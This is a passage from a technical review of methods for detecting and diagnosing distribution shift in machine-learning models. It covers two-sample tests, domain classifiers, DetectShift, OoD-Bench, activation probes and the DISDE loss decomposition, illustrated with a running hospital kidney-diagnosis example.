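| Diffusion model density | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Single normal density, features treated as uncorrelated | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Computing the density score in feature space largely fixed it on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet-200, where it did worse than a single normal distribution. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes or poorly trained. The distance scores are the safer choice for now.

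A large distance means that the network represents an input differently from its training inputs. We can't learn from these experiments whether accuracy falls as the distance grows, because the out-of-distribution images belong to classes the classifier has never seen, so any label it gives them is wrong.

### Two-sample tests

A held-out domain supplies many inputs, so we can compare whole samples instead of scoring one input at a time. *Failing Loudly* first reduces each input to a short list of numbers, such as the class probabilities from a trained classifier, and then compares the held-out sample with fresh data from the training domains. One option is to run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number, which measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. With ten numbers and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, we report a shift if any p-value is below 0.005.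 Another option is a single test on all the numbers, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of pairs within each sample with that of pairs across the two.

A trained classifier worked best for the reduction across the shifts in that study. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) reports that separate tests performed about as well as joint ones.

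The inputs to a test matter more than the choice of test. In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments, a t-test on the likelihood scores flagged 44% of two-image batches of house numbers, about the same as the typicality test. A different model, a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, gave images of letters almost the same scores as images of clothing. With 25 letter images per batch, the typicality and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests each flagged 1% of batches, while MMD, which used information from the images themselves, flagged all of them.

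A low p-value is evidence only that the two samples come from different distributions of the numbers being compared. It doesn't measure lost accuracy, because with enough data even a tiny, harmless difference gives a low p-value.

### The domain classifier

Instead of choosing the numbers in advance, we can train a classifier to find whatever distinguishes the two samples. We mix equal numbers of training and held-out inputs, tag each with its source, and train the classifier to predict the tag. Let s(x) be its estimate of the probability that x is a held-out input. If the estimate is exact, Bayes' rule gives

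s(x) = ½ q(x) / (½ q(x) + ½ p(x)) = q(x) / (q(x) + p(x)).

Then 1 − s(x) = p(x) / (q(x) + p(x)), and dividing one by the other gives

s(x) / (1 − s(x)) = q(x) / p(x).

If the samples differ in size, we multiply the left side by the number of training inputs and divide by the number of held-out inputs.

In the kidney example, 60% of patients in the retirement town are over 70, compared with 20% in the training hospitals. For a patient over 70, s is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so the density ratio is 3. For other patients, s is 1/3 and the ratio is 0.5. The average log ratio over the town's patients is 0.6 log 3 + 0.4 log 0.5, or 0.38 nats, which is the KL divergence of the town's inputs from the training inputs.

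As with any such density ratio, the entropy of the held-out inputs cancels, and so does the effect of coordinates, because an invertible change of coordinates multiplies p(x) and q(x) by the same factor. But the estimated ratio is accurate only if the classifier's probabilities are. We should compute the average on examples the classifier did not train on, since an overfitted classifier exaggerates the difference. If the two samples separate completely, s(x) is close to 1 for every held-out input, and the size of the ratio mostly reflects how confident the classifier is.

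A high average log ratio shows that the held-out inputs differ from the pooled training inputs, and roughly by how much. It doesn't show that the domain is rare among domains, and it can't show that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. It also doesn't track lost accuracy by itself, since the inputs may differ in a feature unrelated to the label.

### DetectShift

*A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) extends the domain classifier to changes in the labels. Its method, DetectShift, estimates the KL divergence of the held-out domain from the training data for the joint distribution of x and y, for x alone and for y alone. It trains one domain classifier on x and y together and another on x. For y, it can train a third classifier or, if the labels are discrete, compare their frequencies. It then averages the estimated log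 density ratios over fresh examples from the held-out domain.

The two conditional divergences follow by subtraction, using the chain rule from earlier:

KL for y given x = KL for (x, y) − KL for x,

KL for x given y = KL for (x, y) − KL for y.

These estimates require the training distribution to cover every input and label that the held-out domain produces.

To turn a statistic T into a test, DetectShift simulates many datasets in which the change in question is absent. With B simulated statistics T_j, the p-value is

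(1 + the number of T_j that are at least T) / (B + 1).

The way to simulate "no change" depends on the hypothesis:

| Distribution tested | How DetectShift simulates no change | False alarm rate at level α | Needs held-out labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Shuffle the tags that mark each example's source | At most α | No |
| y | Shuffle the tags | At most α | Yes |
| x and y jointly | Shuffle the tags | At most α | Yes |
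| x given y | Shuffle the tags within each class | At most α, for discrete labels | Yes |
| y given x | Replace each held-out label with a random draw from a fitted p(y\|x) | At most α plus a term for the error in the fit | Yes |

Only the test for a shift in x works without held-out labels. When those labels are scarce but unlabeled inputs are plentiful, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest first training a domain classifier on x, then using its output in place of x in the classifier that also takes y. This substitution doesn't affect the false alarm guarantees.

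The test for y given x, which matters most for label-conditional shift, has the weakest guarantee against false alarms. The bound on its false alarm rate is the test's nominal level plus the total variation distance between the fitted and true joint distributions of all the held-out labels, which grows with the number of labels. If the true rate of diagnosis is 10% for every patient but the fitted model estimates 12%, the bound for a test at the 5% level is nearly 60% with 500 held-out records and over 90% with 2,500. The actual false alarm rate may be much lower.

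#### Results where the shift is known

In one simulation, x follows N(0, 1) in training and N(λ, 1) in the held-out domain, while y is x plus noise in training and x + θ plus noise in the held-out domain. The true divergences are λ²/2 for x and θ²/2 for y given x, so either can change without affecting the other. Another simulation varies the label frequencies and x given y separately in the same way. Maia Polo and colleagues used 2,500 training and 2,500 test examples from each domain, B = 100, and 100 repetitions of each setting. At the 5% level, each test reported a shift about 5% of the time when nothing had changed. Its power (the probability of detecting a real shift) approached 100% as the relevant shift grew. Shifts of the other kind did not trigger it.

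With 500 examples, DetectShift had about the same power as standard tests to detect changes in the marginal distribution of x or y, and significantly more power than the alternatives to detect changes in either conditional distribution. It also worked well with irrelevant features. For a shift of λ = 0.24 (a divergence of only 0.03 nats), it had about as much power with 400 features as an older binning method had with four.

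These conditions are favorable because the true log ratios are linear in x and y, as logistic regression assumes. In the main simulation, p(y|x) was fitted by linear regression, which also had the right form. In the comparison with other methods, Maia Polo and colleagues supplied the true p(y|x). The simulations therefore provide little evidence about false alarms when the fit is poor.

In a harder test, Maia Polo and colleagues used images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and the text of Amazon food reviews. They divided each collection into two datasets with different class frequencies, without changing what the examples of each class look like. This is label shift, so the distributions of x, y and y given x should change, while that of x given y should not. DetectShift detected every expected change and reported none in x given y, except when the class frequencies were nearly equal in the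 two datasets. The two conditional tests can therefore distinguish an outbreak of disease from a new recording rule, which would also change x given y.

One experiment also measured prediction quality. The training data were MNIST digits, and the held-out data mixed in a growing share, up to 50%, of digits from USPS, another handwritten collection. DetectShift found changes in x and in x given y, but none in y or in y given x. Maia Polo and colleagues took this to mean that correcting for covariate shift should be enough. They used the domain classifier's density ratios for importance weighting, and the reweighted model predicted the mixed data better than the original model.

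This shows that the diagnosis was useful, but it doesn't show that the size of a divergence predicts the size of the loss. The lack of an alarm for a shift in y given x is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because each test set had only about 310 examples and the images alone may nearly reveal which collection they came from. Oda defers the decision when they do. We still have good reasons from outside the test to believe that the relation is stable, since people read a 7 as a 7 in either collection.

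An alarm from DetectShift lets us claim that a particular distribution differs from its counterpart in the pooled training data. To judge rarity, we can use DetectShift's divergence estimates, rather than its p-values, as the scores in a rank test across domains.

### Shifts in features the model ignores

All these detectors can react to differences that don't affect the predictions, such as a new insurer in the patient records when the model gives the insurer no weight.

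One response is to take the features from the model itself, as with the class probabilities and second-to-last-layer features above. Mougan and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the input features. For a linear model with independent features, the share of feature j is its coefficient times the difference between x_j and its mean. A feature with a coefficient of zero therefore has a share of zero, so this method doesn't detect a shift in it.

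Shapley values can also reveal changes that tests on each input separately miss. In one simulation, the label was the product of two features plus noise, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 examples from each distribution, separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 on the features, but below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ on their Shapley values. The relation between inputs and label was the same in both samples, however, so there is little reason to expect a large loss of accuracy. Mougan and colleagues propose Shapley values as an indicator of lost performance, but these experiments measured only whether the distributions differed, not how much accuracy the model lost.

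Shapley values don't remove the need for labels either. Mougan and colleagues simulated a change in the relation between inputs and label, and detected it by training a second model on the new labels and comparing the two models' Shapley values. The original model alone would have produced the same values as before, because the inputs had not changed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for essentially any statistic computed from a single input, some distributions differ from the training distribution but give the statistic the same distribution, so a detector based on that statistic does no better than chance against them. If the statistic comes from the model, these undetectable shifts include changes in anything the model has failed to learn, which is the main weakness of model-derived features. For example, if a kidney model predicts "no diagnosis" for everyone, all its Shapley values are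 zero. Its error rate doubles in the retirement town, but a detector based on those predictions never raises an alarm. Using predicted probabilities instead would solve the problem here, but not for a model that had never learned to use age.

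## Experiments on image and language models

The domains in standard image datasets differ in obvious ways, such as drawing style, hospital or camera location, but which kind of shift each dataset contains is less clear. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimated two kinds of shift in eleven datasets and tested whether the best training method depends on which one dominates.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

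Ye and colleagues' model divides the features of an image into two groups. Some features determine the label in the same way in every domain, as an airplane's shape does. Others, such as its color or whether it is flying, don't determine the label but may vary with the domain. Among the values z of these other features, let S be the set that occurs in only one of two domains and T the set that occurs in both. Diversity shift is

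D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

and correlation shift is

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both measures lie between 0 and 1, and diversity shift reaches 1 when the domains share no values of z. The square root gives little weight to values of z that are rare in either domain.

Diversity shift is an extreme kind of covariate shift. A value that is rare but possible in training belongs to T, so a change in its frequency adds nothing to D_div. In the kidney example, with age as the feature, the retirement town has three times the training hospitals' share of patients over 70, but diversity shift is zero because both age groups occur in both places. Correlation shift is also zero because p(y|x) is unchanged. Both measures would therefore miss a shift of 0.38 nats that doubles the rate of diagnosis.

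A rare kind of image can also show up as correlation shift. For NICO, one of their datasets, Ye and colleagues chose photos so that only 3.7% of the training images with snow showed an animal, and the rest showed a vehicle. In the held-out domain, 90% of the images with snow showed an animal. This is a large label-conditional shift for a classifier that uses only the background, but it is covariate shift for one that uses the whole image. Photos of animals on snow go from 0.9% of the training images to 22.5% of the held-out ones, and people label them "animal" in both.

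### How the estimates work

To estimate the two measures, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the domains apart. The network compresses each image to eight numbers, then predicts the domain from these numbers and the image's label. They then fit kernel density estimates to the eight numbers in each domain, both overall and within each class. Points where either domain's density is below 10⁻¹² count toward diversity shift, and points where both densities exceed 5 × 10⁻⁴ count toward correlation shift.

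Rare inputs often fall between these thresholds. Suppose a single feature follows N(0, 1) in training and N(3, 1) in the held-out domain, and we know both densities exactly. After the method's rescaling, about 21% of held-out inputs lie where the training density is too low to count toward correlation shift but too high to count toward diversity shift. A change in the relation between the feature and the label there would affect neither estimate.

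The method also reweights examples so that every class is equally common in both domains. This removes label shift, but it can make p(y|x) differ between domains even where it was the same before. On the raw kidney records, correlation shift is 0 in the retirement town and 0.07 at the hospital with the new recording rule. After reweighting, it is 0.15 in the town and 0.02 at the hospital. With equal class frequencies, p(y|z) depends only on p(z|y), so D_cor then measures class-conditional shift. Reweighting is reasonable for image collections, whose makers decide how many pictures of each class to include, but would be misleading for hospital records.

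In a controlled test on colored digits, each estimate rose only for the shift it was designed to measure. The correlation between color and digit was 0.1 in training. As Ye and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the held-out domain, estimated correlation shift rose from 0.00 to 0.67, while diversity shift stayed at zero. When they made the held-out digits blue, a color absent from training, diversity shift was 0.93 and correlation shift was 0.00. MMD, which compares only the inputs, was 1.00 for the blue digits but 0.01 for the strongest change in correlation, probably because that change affected only how colors and digits were paired.

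### Where the datasets fall

| Dataset | Main difference between domains | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife camera | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Image style | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Image style | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | Image style | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between color and digit | 0.00 | 0.55 |
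| ImageNet-V2 | New photos of the same classes | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair color | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between background and object | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings and other renditions | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-A | Photos that are hard for classifiers | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most datasets have a sizable shift of only one kind, partly because of how the two shifts are defined. Correlation shift covers only features that both domains share, so it must be near zero when they share almost none. In another test on colored digits, Ye and colleagues kept the correlations between red or green and the digit fixed but increased the difference in the amount of blue between the two domains. The estimated correlation shift fell. The estimate of 0.00 for PACS is therefore not evidence that the relation between image and label is stable.

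Some of the numbers are also unreliable. The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1 and has a standard error of 0.80. ImageNet-R involves a change of style, as PACS does, but its diversity shift is only 0.06. ImageNet-V2 looks almost identical to the original ImageNet, yet its correlation shift is close to that of Colored MNIST. ImageNet-V2 has only about ten images per class, and class densities fitted to so few images will differ even without any shift. A fair baseline would apply the method to two random ImageNet samples of the same size.

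### Which training methods work on which shift

Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training on the pooled data with 15 methods designed for new domains. They used four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three dominated by correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO). On each dataset, a method scored +1 if its accuracy was above the standard-error range of ordinary training, −1 if it was below, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the totals for some of the methods.

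| Training method | Main idea | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Mute the features the network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Make features look alike across domains | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Reduce reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| Ordinary training | Minimize the average error | 0 | 0 |
| IRM | Find features for which one final layer is best in every domain | −1 | 0 |
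| VREx | Penalize differences in error between domains | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | Minimize the error in the worst domain | −1 | +1 |
| DANN | Hide the domain from a domain classifier | −2 | −3 |

No method beat ordinary training in both groups, but this is weak evidence that the kind of shift determines which method is best. The advantage of VREx and GroupDRO under correlation shift came entirely from Colored MNIST, where VREx reached 56.3% accuracy against 29.9% for ordinary training. On CelebA and NICO, both methods were within ordinary training's error range. On PACS, that range was so narrow that a lead of 0.1 percentage points earned a full point in the scoring. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, the researchers also chose settings using labeled data from the held-out domain, which a developer wouldn't have.

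Results on ImageNet-V2, where the estimated shift is mostly correlation shift, also fit the hypothesis. Ordinary training reached 32.4%, ahead of SagNet at 31.0% and RSC at 28.3%, the reverse of their order under diversity shift.

### A conflicting verdict on PACS

*NICO++* also measures two shifts, but by its measures PACS has a large change in the relation between image and label. Its covariate shift is the term d from Ben-David and colleagues' error bound, which compares how often pairs of classifiers disagree in the two domains. If every possible classifier is allowed, this equals

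½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx,

which is 0.4 for the retirement town. A change in how often rare inputs occur therefore counts, even with full overlap.

The paper defines concept shift as how often the two domains' labeling rules disagree, and it approximates each rule with a model trained on that domain. We can average the disagreement over either domain's inputs, and the paper uses both the larger and the smaller average.

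The two studies disagree about PACS because its domains overlap so little. Ye and colleagues leave out inputs that appear in only one domain, so their estimate of relation change is zero. *NICO++* includes them, which probably inflates its estimate because its models have to label unfamiliar styles. Neither estimate can resolve the disagreement. Chen and Xia match inputs across domains, which avoids the problem of missing overlap, but their error bound was loose on PACS.

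*NICO++* argues that a good benchmark should have a large covariate shift, to make the task hard, and a small concept shift, to keep it solvable. By its own measures, its collection of about 232,000 photos has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift of nine datasets. The low concept shift may partly reflect how easily models transfer between its domains, which are all photos. All 80 categories share ten domains, such as "grass", "water" and "dim". With one of the ten held out, a rank test can't give a p-value below 0.1.

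### Splitting the held-out error

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide a model's error instead of measuring the two distributions. They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a final layer, or head, and compute four error rates:

- E₀, the trained model's error in the training domains
- E₁, the lowest held-out error that any head could reach with the same features
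- E₂, the held-out error of the head that does best on training and held-out data together
- E₃, the trained model's actual held-out error.

The actual held-out error is then

E₃ = E₀ + (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂).

A large E₁ − E₀ means that the features don't separate the classes well in the held-out domain. If E₂ − E₁ is large, each domain has its own good head but no single head suits both, so the relation between features and label differs between the domains. If E₃ − E₂ is large, a head that suits both exists, but training didn't find it. In Johansson and colleagues' example with the four quarters of a square, suppose the true rule is "1 if x₂ is positive" and the model has learned "1 if x₁ is negative". E₃ is then 100%, and the other three error rates are zero.

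This design can therefore distinguish a change in the relation between features and label from a failure to extrapolate, at least within the model's features. It requires enough held-out labels to fit new heads. Because the features may omit information in the image, a change in their relation to the label doesn't imply a change in p(y|x) for the full image.

Galstyan and colleagues measure covariate shift by how far a domain classifier's accuracy on the features exceeds chance. In their version of colored digits, each domain had its own random color for each digit. Most training methods made the training domains indistinguishable from each other, but the new domain remained distinguishable from them. The classes remained separable within each domain, but the trained heads usually misclassified more than 80% of images from the new domain. This error tended to be higher when the domains were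 easier to distinguish, with a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5. One method with a strong enough penalty on domain information made all the domains indistinguishable, and error on the new domain fell to 9%, the same as in training.

On Camelyon17, how easily a classifier could tell the hospitals apart did not correlate with the error. For models that performed well, the largest component of the error was E₁ − E₀, so the features were poor for the new hospital. Training only the head of a pretrained network, with its features fixed, gave an error of 7.0% at the test hospital, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also differed in design and pretraining, so fixing the features may not explain the whole improvement.

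### What pooled test sets hide

The studies above mostly evaluate a model by its average performance on a held-out domain. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher average accuracy in the held-out one. Some researchers have concluded that features that help in the training domains but hurt elsewhere are uncommon in practice.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for held-out examples on which this pattern reverses. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which held-out examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimizer to search for the subset of these examples on which accuracy correlated most negatively with accuracy on fresh data from the training domains. To check the result, they computed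 the correlation on models that had not been used to select the subset.

| Held-out data | Examples | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| VLCS (photos of objects) | 2,656 | 800 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 |
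| PACS | 3,929 | 250 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. Choosing a model by its accuracy in the training domains would therefore tend to improve the overall average but give worse results on most of these X-rays. The label score is also an average, so it can be unremarkable even when a group like this exists.

General difficulty doesn't explain the subsets, because the correlation was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples. Distance from the training data doesn't explain them either. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images farthest from the training domains in the embedding of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the correlation was often positive. A score computed from the inputs in that embedding would probably miss the subsets.

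We would expect this reversal if some feature related differently to the label in these subsets, but the experiment didn't measure p(x) or p(y|x). The search also had thousands of examples to choose from, so it might find such subsets even without a change of domain. Running it on fresh data from the training domains would show how often they exist there.

### Probes on a language model's activations

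A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that uses a language model's internal activations to predict something about the text the model is processing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of numbers called latents. Most latents are zero for any given text, and many respond to one recognizable concept.

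The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for the model Gemma-2-9B and made or found shifted versions of eight of them. Three changed the language, and three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The other two were "extreme" versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Each shifted test had 300 examples. The sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse on these tests than logistic regression on the original activations.

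In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent achieved an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. The latent was less active on the phrase in all 15 other languages tested, and inactive in French. An inactive latent is therefore good evidence that the phrase is absent from an English text, but much weaker evidence for a French one. Translation changes how the latent relates to the label but not how the full text does.

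Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether latents irrelevant to the task caused the drop in AUROC under the shift. Removing them raised the AUROC by 0.024 on "living room" and by 0.052 on entailment, much less than the shift had lowered it.

The study describes all eight changes as covariate shift, but this is an assumption based on how the datasets were made. The assumption is safe for translation, since anyone can check whether a text mentions a living room, but less certain for grammar, because annotators' standards may vary. On 1,000 sentences from the original grammar dataset, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. The experiments can compare two kinds of probe under the same shift, but they can't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from covariate shift and how much from label-conditional shift.

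### Variables missing from the representation

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, analyze what happens when a text's embedding omits relevant information. Let X be the text and Z facts outside it, such as who wrote or labeled it. They assume that a model's expected loss given X and Z is the same in both domains, and that the training distribution covers every X and Z in the held-out domain. If we knew X and Z completely, importance weighting would give the held-out loss without held-out labels.

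In practice, the weights depend only on h(X). The resulting estimate of the held-out loss can be wrong by at most

ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Here σ² is the average squared error when predicting the loss from h(X), and ν² is the average over training data of the squared density ratio of the embeddings, (q(h)/p(h))². ν² is 1 without a shift and 2 for the ages in the retirement town. We can estimate σ and ν from data, but the other three terms describe the missing information. C_Y measures how much that information would help predict the loss, C_D measures how much it would add to the density ratio, and ρ measures how strongly the two contributions are correlated.

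If we also have held-out labels, we can calculate how large the product ρ · C_Y · C_D must be to explain the observed loss. Lin and colleagues did this for GPT-4.1, using the MATH collection of competition problems as the training distribution and altered versions of those problems as the held-out data. "Simple" alterations kept the reasoning the same, and "hard" ones changed it. The weighted estimates were too optimistic for both, but more so for the hard problems, where the omitted variables had to be much stronger to explain the loss.

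The apparent covariate shift depended on the representation. With embeddings from older language models, ν² was close to 1 for the hard problems, which suggests almost complete overlap. With GPT-4.1's own representation, ν² was much larger. One representation based on word lists gave a negative estimate, although ν² is the average of a square and can't be negative.

This analysis measures covariate shift in the embedding and assumes no label-conditional shift given X and Z. It attributes any remaining gap to missing variables, although badly estimated weights could also produce one. For math problems, p(y|x) is stable because a problem has the same correct answer in any collection. The lost accuracy therefore comes from the model's failure on unfamiliar problems. Lin and colleagues expect that GPT-4.1's training data included MATH, so memorized solutions may explain part of the difference.

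In another experiment, they knew the missing variables. They generated labels for Amazon product reviews from ten features of the text, hid some of the features from the model, and moved from reviews of musical instruments to those of office products. Training the model to minimize the worst-case loss under the bound worked better than ordinary importance weighting, and the advantage grew with the strength of the hidden features. However, they had set the strength to its true value, which a developer wouldn't know.

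### Predicting whether code is correct

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge their own work with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers tried to predict both whether a program would pass its tests and whether the model's judgment of it was right.

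The simplest predictor is the probability the model gives to its answer, which needs no training. The second is a probe on the activations. The third uses only a six-dimensional part of the activations, chosen because copying it from one program's run into another's tends to transfer the verdict. The table shows each predictor's AUROC on the programming language it was trained on, then its average AUROC when tested on a different one. The languages are Python, C++ and Java, and the programming problems come from the same set.

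| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, verdict | Qwen3-Coder, program | gpt-oss, verdict | gpt-oss, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| Probe on all activations | 0.76 → 0.67 | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Probe on six dimensions | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.65 | 0.85 → 0.67 |

The trained probes lost accuracy in a new language, while the answer probability hardly changed. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the six-dimensional probe outperformed the best predictor that doesn't use this causal method by an average of 0.04 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06). It had no such advantage for gpt-oss.

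AUROC depends only on how a score ranks examples, so it can stay stable while the relation between score and outcome changes. In the evaluation data, 42% of Qwen3-Coder's Python programs passed their tests, compared with 24% of its C++ programs. The same answer probability could therefore imply a lower chance of success in C++, even if it ranks programs equally well in both languages.

Pooling programs across problems makes the predictors look better here too, because much of their success comes from recognizing problems that the model tends to fail. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the AUROC for program correctness in a new language was 0.58 to 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 for the pooled data. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on activations from before the model had written any code did as well within one language as a probe on the finished program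 (0.89 for both).

The researchers also took predictors trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and tested them on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks. For Qwen3-Coder's programs, the full probe's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.66. But a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.69 there, so most of the drop comes from a harder prediction task and only about 0.03 from the transfer. For the verdicts, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on BigCodeBench reached 0.64, so the transfer accounts for about 0.16 of that drop.

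Campos and colleagues didn't measure how far the activations had shifted or whether their relation to correctness had changed, so the loss of 0.16 could come from either shift. Training a probe on both benchmarks together would help separate the two, as Galstyan and colleagues' shared head does. If that probe did well on both benchmarks, it would show that a common relation exists and that the original probe failed to find it.

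## Attributing lost accuracy in tabular data

With labels from a held-out domain, we can measure how much accuracy a model lost there and try to divide the loss between the two shifts. We observe the error before and after both shifts, but not the error that either shift would have caused alone. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023; journal version in *Operations Research*, 2026), Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky estimate the error from each shift with a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition).

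### The three-term sum

Let ℓ_p(x) be the model's expected loss at x when the label follows p(y|x), and ℓ_q(x) its expected loss when the label follows q(y|x). We can compare the two only at inputs that occur in both domains. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared input distribution,

c(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high where both densities are high and zero where either is zero. The change in average loss is then

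E_q[ℓ_q] − E_p[ℓ_p] = (E_c[ℓ_p] − E_p[ℓ_p]) + E_c[ℓ_q − ℓ_p] + (E_q[ℓ_q] − E_c[ℓ_q]).

The first term measures the change in accuracy when the inputs shift from p to c under the training relation. The second measures the change when the relation shifts and the inputs stay at c. The third measures the change when the inputs shift from c to q under the new relation.

We can't sample from c, so we reweight the examples we have. Dividing c(x) by p(x) gives q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), up to a constant. When half the pooled data is held-out, this ratio is s(x), the domain classifier's estimate of the probability that x is a held-out input. Each training example therefore gets the weight s(x), and each held-out example gets 1 − s(x). If held-out examples make up a different share α of the pooled data, we divide both weights by (1 − α)s(x) + α(1 − s(x)). The weighted average losses on the training and held-out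 examples estimate E_c[ℓ_p] and E_c[ℓ_q], respectively.

The table applies the sum to the kidney model, which predicts "no diagnosis" for everyone. The numbers are percentage points of error. The last hospital has both of the first two changes.

| New hospital | Rise in error | Inputs, p to c | Relation | Inputs, c to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| New recording rule | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
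| More disease (label shift) | 10 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| Older patients and new rule | 21 | 4 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In the first row, 36% of patients in the shared distribution are over 70, compared with 20% in training and 60% in the retirement town. The error on the shared distribution is 14%, so the first term is 4 points and the third is the remaining 6. In the third row, the loss from label shift appears almost entirely in the relation term. DISDE also works with other variables in place of x. With y, it assigns all ten points in that row to the change in how common the disease is.

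### What each term suggests

Cai and colleagues propose a remedy for each term. If the first term is large, the held-out domain has more inputs of the kind that were already hard in training, so reweighting the training data may help. If the relation term is large, the remedy is to collect new labels from the held-out domain or to add a missing feature that would make the relation stable. If the third term is large, the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, so the remedy is to collect labeled examples of them.

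Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the first and third terms is somewhat arbitrary. In the retirement town, the third term is larger, although a fifth of the training patients were over 70. Neither remedy would help there anyway, because the model already uses the best rule based on age.

We can separate harder cases from a worse model by replacing the loss with regret, which is the model's loss minus the best model's loss in each domain. All four hospitals in the table then have a regret of zero, because fewer than half of the patients in any age group have a diagnosis. In the appendix to the journal version, Cai and colleagues divide both loss and regret for an employment model, comparing people aged 25 or under with people aged 18 or over. The model's accuracy was lowest on the shared ages, 18 to 25, because young adults may be either working or studying. Its regret,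 however, rose from the first group to the shared ages and again from the shared ages to the second group.

A large third term also does not show whether the relation changed beyond the shared inputs. In case C, where the true relation flattened beyond x = 2 in every domain, squared error rose by about 7.7. About 7.5 of that falls into the third term, because the shared distribution centers on x = 1.5 and contains few inputs far beyond 2. The third term is the same in the alternative world, where the relation flattens only in the held-out domain. The remaining 0.2 correctly goes to the first term in case C and to the relation term in the alternative world, but such a small difference would be easy to miss in noisy data.

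If the domains barely overlap, a few examples carry most of the weight and the estimates become noisy. A domain classifier that is nearly always right and confident is a warning sign of this. Cai and colleagues advise leaving out any feature that merely identifies the dataset. They also tried other shared distributions. One proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x) gave similar results, but one that kept only inputs with a density ratio above a cutoff was sensitive to the cutoff.

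DISDE compares two distributions at a time, so judging whether a domain is rare still requires a rank test across domains. The relation term could serve as the score for that test, and researchers have used a similar approach on ecosystem-flux sites.

### Employment and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts that they had partly constructed. The table gives the lost accuracy in percentage points.

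| Test | Inputs, p to c | Relation | Inputs, c to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, people up to 25 to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, too many people up to 25 to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

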